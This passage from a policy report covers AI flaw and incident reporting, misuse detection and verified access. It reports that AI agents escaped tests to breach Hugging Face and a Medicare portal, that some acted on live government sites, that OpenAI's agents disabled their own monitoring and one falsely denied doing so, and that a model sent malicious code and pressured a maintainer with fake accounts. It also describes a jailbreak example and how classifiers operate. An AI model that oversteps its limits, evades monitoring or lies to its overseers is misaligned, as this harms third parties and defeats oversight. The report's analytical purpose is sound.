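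A longer form can be worthwhile if it collects the details developers need. Developers told the researchers that these include the model, its version, how the tester accessed it, and where the tester was, since laws differ by country. Most forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box. Only CERT and Google ask whether the tester has already published the flaw or is about to, though recipients consider this critical for deciding what to fix first. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on child sexual abuse material within its reporting system, although Google directs people to a separate channel for illegal content.

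Many AI researchers didn't know these reporting systems existed, or couldn't tell which one applied to their flaw. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three through its vulnerability programme. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them.

### One flaw, three providers

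FLARE-AI is an attempt at a common reporting form. Its design drew on consultations between June and August 2025 with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine from AI developers, 14 academics and four from coordinating bodies such as CERT. Testers wanted fewer questions and recipients wanted more detail, so the form includes only questions relevant to the case.

Suppose a tester finds a role-play that makes the bank's chatbot explain how to open an account under a false name. The prompt works in 12 of 40 attempts on the bank's model. The tester also tries it on models from two rival providers, where it works in six and two of 40 attempts. In outline, she would report it through FLARE-AI like this:

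1. **Classify the flaw.** The form asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She answers no, yes and no. A yes to the last question would have brought up guidance on which authorities to contact, and the form would not have accepted the report.
2. **Describe it.** Because someone could misuse the flaw, the form adds questions about malicious use. She has to fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. She names all three models and adds her success counts.
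3. **Identify the broken rules.** The form displays links to the relevant policies for the products she has selected.
4. **Generate the report.** She gets a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. She can download it and stop there, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy.
5. **Send it.** FLARE-AI suggests the three developers, along with coordinators and databases. She picks the recipients, and the system sends the report to each of them.

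If the three providers were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, their separate forms would have at least 17 required fields in total. The shared report saves the tester a modest amount of time, and she no longer has to find three forms and work out which ones accept the kind of flaw she found. It also helps the provider whose model complied only twice in 40 attempts, because its engineers might otherwise try the prompt ten times, see ten refusals and close the case.

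Delivering the report leaves open the question of when anyone may publish. Suppose the three providers need 10, 30 and 75 days to fix the flaw. If the fastest one announces its fix and the prompt on day 10, the other two providers' customers are exposed for another 20 and 65 days. The tester would be wise to include CERT, which can negotiate a common date, and to leave public databases off the list of recipients until the slowest provider has finished.

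It is too early to say whether FLARE-AI will get more flaws fixed. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to improvements in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether more people report flaws and whether recipients handle the reports faster. Several organisations have promised to accept reports from the system, but this does not oblige them to act on those reports.

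Sharing flaw reports also creates a security risk. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is why FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. But every recipient still gets a copy, so a report sent to a dozen organisations can leak from any of them.

### What developers must tell governments

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Article 55 of the EU AI Act require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. FLARE-AI covers more events than these laws do, but it is not a way to comply with them.

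| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or certain deception by a model against its developer | Essentially the same | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
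| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for an imminent risk | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

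Starting in 2027, Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours, under the same law that introduces its audits. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, "without undue delay" means between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Only the EU penalty is likely to worry a large developer. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million in California. But a penalty matters only if the incident is reportable, and the criteria for reporting are narrow. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November 2026.

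Improving these definitions may take years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of what companies had to report was still not settled.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly entered systems without permission, mostly during tests. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts the best-known case. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

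The table sets out who disclosed this and other incidents, and when.

| Incident | Who found or disclosed it | Who heard, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, July | OpenAI disclosed it | The public and the EU's AI Office |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal, June | OpenAI found it | The Australian government in September, about a month after OpenAI found it |
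| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside laboratory's test, May | Google confirmed it when *The Wall Street Journal* asked | The public, after a wait of nearly two months |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications on a live US government site, May and August | Anthropic reported it | The State Department on 8 October and the public a day later |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic found it in late September | The police in early October |
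| OpenAI's agents weaken the company's own safety monitoring | OpenAI disclosed it | The public on 20 October |
| An Anthropic model submits malicious code to a real software project, July | The UK AI Security Institute, which was running the test, investigated it | The public, with a full account in October |

Many other cases came out months late. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists a leak of 53 ChatGPT users' images among OpenAI's admissions. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that some AI companies disclosed incidents only after independent researchers had found them.

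California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI was required to notify the office, because the breach caused no death, injury, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. Some lawyers also argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers tests of this kind, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

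The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring may come closer to meeting California's definition, because one of its categories requires no injury. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring and that one then falsely denied doing so. The false denial looks like deception, but it is less clear whether an over-persistent agent on a routine task shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge that.

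The UK test shows a different gap in the American and European duties. They fall on developers, who may have nothing to report if an outside tester doesn't tell them what happened. In the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute says no harm resulted. A government body was running the model, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off.

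These laws would not have prevented the longest delays. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, uses the Philadelphia case to argue that several clocks run at once. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip and told the police soon afterwards. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. OpenAI failed more plainly in the Medicare case. It knew about the breach for a month before telling the government, and would have missed both the 15-day and the 72-hour deadlines if the breach had been reportable.

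OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 55 would not have helped much, since they require a report to a regulator or another public authority, and not to the organisation whose system the agent entered, which needs to check for damage and fix the vulnerability.

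### Near misses and missing reporters

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance with a broader definition. It defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits set by its operator, whether or not any outsider is harmed. A *near miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

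The visa applications seem to fit the definition of a control incident well, since the developer had told the model to use a practice copy of the form. The agencies exclude cases where an attacker's instructions were the primary cause, so the bank's false-name jailbreak would not count. They also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause before putting the system back into service.

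GovAI wants much of this to be compulsory. It recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and rules on which data developers must keep. It also wants more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. If a maintainer who receives malicious code can't tell whose agent sent it, they don't know which developer to alert.

Developers run enormous numbers of tests, so a loose definition of a near miss could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. But a rule that requires reports only after an injury collects very little about failures that nearly caused one, and it would have left most of the 2026 incidents unreported.

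Even a broader duty on developers would miss some systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running locally, could power a self-spreading computer worm. The developer of a downloaded model can't see what it does, so the first person to notice an incident is likely to be a victim or an independent researcher. Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents.

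A coalition of more than 120 organisations has proposed an exchange for reporting incidents involving AI agents, according to Axios' *Tech giants are pushing for a new AI agent incident reporting framework*. The exchange's members would include cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure as well as developers. They would report events such as an agent gaining unauthorised access or continuing to probe a target after suspicion arises.

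### The White House changes its approach

In October 2026 the US government tried to make reporting compulsory. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. The task force still warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

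By November the emphasis had moved to incentives. The task force met on 12 November, but accounts differ on whom it wanted to protect. Constantin, citing Reuters, says the task force discussed letting banks, energy firms and other operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) says it encouraged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by a software company, also describes relief of at least 12 months for AI companies.

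In a memo dated 7 December, the White House told agencies to review their rules on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months to act, and companies remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*).

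The memo asks agencies to ease liability but does not itself give any company immunity. It also can't stop a private lawsuit or a case brought by a state. A separate 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but a stopgap measure kept those protections in place only until 11 December, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

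Protecting organizations that report incidents from punishment weakens accountability more when the organization caused the incident. A bank that reports an attack on its systems is the victim, so promising not to punish it for coming forward does little to weaken accountability. An AI developer that reports a break-in by its own agent caused the problem. If the report also protects it from the consequences of the break-in, the developer has to explain what happened but is not held fully accountable.

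Still, there is a good reason to offer developers some legal protection. As Hoefer observes, a candid report sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is the evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor would most want. A company that fears this will write less or have its lawyers handle the report.

US aviation offers narrower protection for people who report mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. A similar rule for AI might protect developers that promptly report near misses, while leaving them liable for a breach like the one at Hugging Face. GovAI also recommends safe harbors for early, candid reports, but only on a trial basis.

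### Publishing early without helping attackers

Publishing a software vulnerability before a patch exists gives attackers time to exploit it, but doing so often takes skill. Anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chat window, and users can do little to protect themselves because only the provider can change the model. The case for a period of secrecy is therefore stronger for jailbreaks than for most software vulnerabilities.

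The bank, however, could use an early warning to stop its chatbot from discussing how to open an account until the provider had fixed the model. It would need to know which models are affected and what kind of request gets through, but not the exact prompt. The tester could therefore announce the flaw and her success rates early, and share the working prompt only with the providers and a few trusted testers.

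Withholding the prompt prevents outsiders from checking whether the flaw was real or whether the fix works. A provider could announce that it had solved the problem after ten clean tests, and nobody could contradict it. The prompt should therefore be published eventually, even though publishing it may never be completely safe if the fix is only partial. A fixed deadline, with an extension for a provider that can show progress, is better than waiting for a perfect fix that may not exist.

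Keeping a flaw secret helps least when a model's weights are public. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so delaying disclosure won't make those copies safe. Attackers also have less need for a prompt that bypasses the model's safeguards, because they can remove the safeguards by retraining their own copy.

Incidents are easier to publish safely than jailbreaks. A developer can say which system its agent entered, when, and what data the agent accessed without explaining how it got in. Even naming the system may invite other attackers before the vulnerability is fixed, so it makes sense to tell the victim first, then the regulator, and the public once the victim has fixed it.

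The risk of helping attackers can justify delaying public disclosure for a few weeks, but it does not explain why OpenAI took a month to email the Australian government. OpenAI said it wanted to complete its investigation first. Early findings can be wrong, but a company can label them as preliminary and correct them later, while the victim secures its system and saves its logs.

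## Finding and stopping misuse of deployed models

Providers search their own traffic for misuse because people who misuse a model don't report it, and their victims may never learn that a model was involved.

Suppose someone asks a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, to write code that exploits a flaw in a bank's payment software. A thief and a security tester hired by the bank might make this request in much the same words.

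### One request, from account to appeal

The first thing the provider knows about a request is which account sent it. The account may be linked to an email address, a payment card or an identity document. Businesses usually connect with an API key, a secret string that works like a password, so anyone who steals the key looks like the customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's records linked those attacks to the victim's account.

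Unauthorised resellers also hide who is using a model, because buyers' requests go through the reseller's accounts or stolen keys. If one account is closed, the buyer can switch to another. Buyers may also be victims. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but passed the requests to a different model and stole its customers' Anthropic logins.

Classifiers, usually smaller models trained to recognise forbidden content, then check the request and the reply. Checking both helps because an innocent-looking question can produce a harmful answer. In tests by Anthropic, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased computing by 50%. The company therefore added a first check that uses little computing power and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate check instead of refusing them.

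The first check flags about 5.5% of exchanges for a second look, according to United Nations University. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that the whole system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give, though an attack could still have succeeded on some of them.

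Instead of refusing a request, OpenAI sometimes delays the reply for an extra check, and after many risky requests it may temporarily check everything an account sends. When Claude Opus 5 blocks a request for a penetration test, Anthropic's apps switch to an older model, according to SecurityWeek. After a backlash in June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell users about refusals and downgrades (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Without such notice, a tester may mistake the weaker model's failure for the stronger one's.

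An attacker can ask a model for an exploit in small pieces that each look harmless. To find such patterns, Anthropic uses software that summarises large numbers of conversations and groups similar ones, so that investigators don't have to read them all. This works only if the provider has kept the conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default retention period of 30 days for the company's models most capable of hacking, but some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps nothing.

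Splitting work between companies defeats this analysis more thoroughly than splitting it between accounts at one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video models apparently made by other companies. OpenAI could see the prompts but not what the operation did with them elsewhere.

Human investigators can look beyond the conversation by checking whether the targeted system belongs to a real bank, comparing the account's activity with public reports of attacks, and asking other companies what they have seen. But they still can't tell from the prompt whether the bank agreed to a test.

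If the provider decides to act, it usually suspends the account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes this process for models that the company rates a high or critical cyber risk. A business customer can attach a separate code to each of its users, which lets OpenAI suspend a single user after human review and warnings. Without those codes, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation. If the bank's chatbot ran on one of these models without the codes, one fraudster could cause every customer to lose access to it.

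Someone banned by one provider can open an account at another, so providers sometimes warn each other or the authorities. The police can also ask for records. US agencies can request that a provider preserve data for 90 days, although Anthropic notes that such a request doesn't by itself require the company to hand anything over. If an agency waits two months before asking, the provider may have already deleted the conversation, unless it kept a copy because the conversation was flagged.

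Finally, the user can appeal. OpenAI's cyber suspensions last seven days, and a user who needs access sooner can contact support. Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 690,000 in the first half (Anthropic, 2025). It received about 52,000 appeals in the second half and reversed about 1,700 bans, according to figures from its Transparency Hub republished by No AI Lockout, a campaign against account closures.

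About 3% of appeals therefore succeeded, but this doesn't show that 97% of bans were right. Most banned users never appealed. Many were presumably spammers who opened another account, while some honest users may have given up. The company also decided the appeals itself. An independent reviewer who checked a random sample of bans could estimate the error rate much better.

### The cases that providers publish

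OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on misuse they have stopped. The cases from 2025 include ordinary crime as well as espionage. Anthropic (2025) describes a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service that created false identities. OpenAI's October report covers an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to make its existing work more efficient. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes more romance scams and several covert influence operations.

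Anthropic's September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026. The table gives five of its cases.

| Who, according to Anthropic | What they used Claude for | What they had achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Spies linked to the Russian state | Building and running phishing campaigns and malware | Stolen mail from at least eight organisations |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Finding exposed logins, breaking in and extracting data | More than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
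| A French-speaking hacktivist | Attacking European political parties, media and think tanks | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Writing pro-Russian scripts for a radio station | Daily broadcasts |
| A French advertising agency | Writing and rewriting articles for about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles, with few real readers |

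Anthropic banned the accounts, used the cases to improve its detection, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's sources of leads as its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, partners and public information. Outsiders can be essential, as in the radio case, which began with a tip from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

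Anthropic describes these operations as "disrupted", but in most of the table's cases the actor had already done serious harm. The hacktivist's campaign lasted a month and affected 14 organisations before monitoring ended it. Ending it may have spared later victims.

The cases are also a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, June 2025) says that four of its ten cases probably came from China. This doesn't show that 40% of all misuse comes from China, because OpenAI may have looked harder for Chinese operations, found them easier to recognise, or considered them more worth publishing.

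The reports also don't show how much misuse the companies miss. If a provider finds 10 operations, there may have been 11 or 1,000. A provider could estimate its detection rate by having trusted testers run realistic but harmless operations through ordinary accounts, without warning the investigators, and counting how many the investigators noticed. This is the same idea as a regulator's canaries in an audit.

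Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these operations, apart from one case of someone copying a model's abilities, and credits the models' safeguards against hacking. The safeguards may well have helped, but Mythos was available only to vetted organisations, and Fable was on the market for less than three months of the period. Criminals may also have preferred cheaper models that were good enough, or misused the new ones undetected.

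The reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen. One case is enough to show that a single person with stolen keys can run a campaign against dozens of organisations. Measuring how much the model contributed requires a comparison, and Anthropic's statements that such work would once have needed a team are its investigators' judgements. A company that sells both powerful models and assurances about their safety also has some interest in reporting impressive cases that end successfully.

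### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 95% of malicious accounts and only 1% of the others. It will flag 95 offenders and 9,999 innocent users, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right. The detector is good, but offenders are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false flags than correct ones.

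Now suppose 2,000 of the innocent users are security researchers. Their requests look like an attacker's, so the detector flags 60% of these researchers. To reduce mistakes, the provider adds a second check with the same error rates and acts only if both checks flag an account. The table treats the two checks' errors as independent.

| Accounts | Number | Flagged by the first check | Flagged by both |
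|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Security researchers | 2,000 | 1,200 | 720 |
| Everyone else | 997,900 | 9,979 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,274 | 910 |

Researchers hold 0.2% of accounts but receive more than a tenth of the flags when the provider uses only one check. Adding the second check removes nearly all the false flags on ordinary users and raises the share of correct flags from under 1% to about 10%. But four-fifths of the remaining flags are on researchers' accounts. If the provider suspended all 910 accounts still flagged, it would cut off eight researchers for every offender.

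The actual result would probably be worse for researchers. If both checks react to the same features of a request, such as working attack code, a researcher who fails the first will usually fail the second too, and adding more checks of the same kind won't solve this.

At ten minutes per account, human review of the 11,274 flags from the first check would take almost 1,900 hours. Reviewing the 910 would take about 150 hours, which is feasible, but the reviewer needs information that isn't in the conversation.

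One source of that information is an identity check done in advance. If 1,500 of the 2,000 researchers had verified accounts that were exempt from the checks, the number of researchers flagged by both checks would fall from 720 to 180, and about a quarter of all flags would be correct. But the provider would no longer notice a thief who took over one of the 1,500 accounts.

These numbers are invented and refer to accounts, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' refusal rate of 0.05% is a share of exchanges. Their result also doesn't show how many of the refusals were mistakes. Even at that rate, an account with 1,000 exchanges would have about a 39% chance of at least one refusal if refusals fell at random. Providers therefore have good reason to suspend people for repeated flags rather than a single one.

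### Verified access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give organisations that maintain critical software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. The aim was to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers got similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Attackers can still exploit such flaws until somebody fixes them and users install the fixes. The report also announced about 150 more places in the project.

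OpenAI had begun its own programme two months earlier, with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's short list of organisations with OpenAI's initial approach of trying to admit many people and give them more powerful tools as they passed stricter checks.

The two companies' approaches have since become more similar, and both now have a broad lower tier with narrower tiers above it. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's published rules for Daybreak, the current form of its programme.

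| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Anthropic, usually within two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Anthropic, working with the US government |
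| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised tests and some specialised models | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red members with separate approval | OpenAI's most capable model for security work | OpenAI |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access tiers differed in May. The ordinary model refused to write code demonstrating a published vulnerability, but the model available to verified users wrote it. That model refused to run the code against a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

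Anthropic's best models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reports that some groups have already tried to get access to restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and access programmes. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked.

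To protect verified accounts, Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. Anthropic also keeps monitoring verified users, and most must let it keep their data. Verification establishes who someone is, which is useful if something goes wrong, but it is weaker evidence of what they intend. For example, one attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies the same person had broken into and extorted.

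### Who stays outside

A freelance tester can get Anthropic's lowest access tier with a passport and a selfie, but can't get the tier that covers penetration tests. OpenAI's Daybreak Red is also closed to individual applicants. If a bank hires the freelancer to attack its payment software, the bank's written permission won't be enough to get access. A small company can qualify for Anthropic's middle tier if, for example, it is at least a year old, has two certified testers and can show recent work. It then needs a separate approval to work for clients.

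*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that restricted access favours companies with large security budgets over the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Those companies depend on the same software, which attackers can target with automated tools. The objection is strongest for GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released the model to a small number of approved customers because it could be used for attacks.

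Maintainers can apply for Anthropic's lowest tier. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic also promises $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source projects, and describes a way to share a powerful model without giving people direct access. A customer submits code and receives a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask the model to write an exploit. This lowers the risk considerably, though a list of flaws in widely used open-source code would also help an attacker, so the provider still has to watch who requests one.

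Neither programme helps researchers who test whether a chatbot will assist with fraud. Anthropic's programme changes only its cyber safeguards, and OpenAI's is for authorised security work on computer systems. Researchers who study scams, biased advice or harmful images can therefore still be flagged, even if they have passed every identity check.

The companies also decide alone in most cases. Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, a power that worried Longpre and colleagues when they discussed safe harbors. An independent appeal would be particularly useful here, because a company's rejection may keep someone from doing a job as well as from using a product. A government can also overrule the company and shut defenders out, as the US did with export controls in June 2026.

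### Asking every customer for a name

Providers that offer verified access ask for identification from people who want more than the ordinary service. A broader proposal, borrowed from banking, would require providers to know all their customers, or at least those who use a lot of computing power. Egan and Heim proposed such a scheme in 2023 for companies that rent out the computers used to train the most advanced models. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

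Those proposals concern people who train models, but most misuse involves people who only use them. Some providers have begun checking users' identities. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* preserves a notice in which Anthropic announced checks for "a few use cases", to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal duties.

Requiring users to prove their identity would make it harder for a banned user to return and easier for the police to find a suspect. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and an identity check links a legal name to those conversations. A dissident might reasonably avoid a service that could be forced to disclose that link. Some people also lack the documents needed to pass a check.

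Collections of identity records also attract thieves. In Anthropic's espionage case, the attackers stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals can use documents stolen from one organisation to pass identity checks at others. In another Anthropic case, the attacker got victims to complete a genuine identity check and then took over the verified session.

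One compromise is a credential that proves something about a person without naming them. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, describes a credential that proves to a website that its holder is a real person. The issuer gives each person only one. A provider could use these credentials to stop a banned user from opening 50 new accounts, and wouldn't need to learn the user's name. They would be less useful to the police, who would want the name, and people could still lend or sell their credentials.

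For ordinary chat, requiring every user to identify themselves seems to sacrifice too much privacy for what it would achieve, since the most damaging cases often involved stolen access. The requirement is easier to justify for tools that can attack computer systems, because fewer people need access and the potential harm is greater.

### Identifiers for agents

An agent can cause trouble on websites that have no relationship with its provider. When an OpenClaw agent targeted a maintainer under an invented identity, the maintainer had nobody to complain to. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each running instance of an AI system carry an identifier that others can use to look up information about it, such as who developed it and whether it has been involved in incidents.

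An agent could present a signed code when it opens an account on a bank's website. If it then tried thousands of passwords, the bank could report the code to the agent's provider, which would find the session and suspend the user. The bank wouldn't need the user's name, just as a driver can report a number plate without knowing who owns the car. In a serious case, a court could order the provider to disclose the name.

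A permanent identifier would also let websites track a user across sites and learn, for example, that the agent booking a clinic appointment and the agent reading political news belong to the same person. Providers could prevent this by issuing a different code for each website and keeping the link between the codes private, but the provider would still have a detailed record of the user's activity.

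Identifiers work best when an honest user's agent malfunctions. An attacker who runs an agent on their own machine can leave the identifier out, and an agent run with a stolen API key will carry the victim's identifier. Websites could refuse agents that have no identifier, but they would then have to distinguish agents from people, and might end up demanding identification from everyone.

### Models that anyone can download

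If an attacker downloads a model with public weights, retrains it to remove the safeguards and runs it on their own computer, the developer has no account to suspend and no conversation to read. The attacker could ask the model for an exploit without anyone else knowing.

This also limits what monitoring can achieve on hosted services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some actors use different models for different stages of their work. An actor could use a hosted model for harmless-looking tasks and a downloaded one for tasks that would be flagged. The software for running automated attacks is also publicly available, and Anthropic found that several groups in its report had used it.

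Some controls remain after a model is downloaded. Large models need powerful computers, so many people run them on rented machines or through hosting companies. These providers have customer accounts and can investigate complaints, but they have no control over a small model run on a laptop. The developer's best opportunity to prevent misuse is before release, when it can test what the model would do with its safeguards removed and decide not to publish the weights.

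Filtering training data can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering is probably less suited to preventing fraud and hacking, because a model that can write a polite letter or repair a program already has much of the skill they require.

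After a model's release, the evidence of misuse comes mostly from victims. For example, a bank's logs may show where an attack came from, payments can lead to a suspect, and the police may find the model on a seized computer. Model fingerprints can help identify which model it was, and output watermarks may occasionally help too. The bank can also fix the flaw in its payment software, which protects it whether the attacker used a hosted model, a downloaded one or none.

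The table compares these mechanisms for four ways of accessing a model. "Attributes" means the mechanism helps identify the person responsible.

| Mechanism | Own account on a hosted service | Stolen key or reseller | Work split between providers | Downloaded model on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Deters and attributes | Points to the wrong person | Attributes each part, if every provider checks | No effect |
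| Input and output classifiers | Prevent and detect | Prevent and detect | Miss parts that look harmless | No effect |
| Analysis across conversations | Detects | Detects, if behaviour differs from the owner's | Detects one provider's part | No effect |
| Suspension | Prevents further use and deters a little | Prevents use until the next key | Interrupts one part | No effect |
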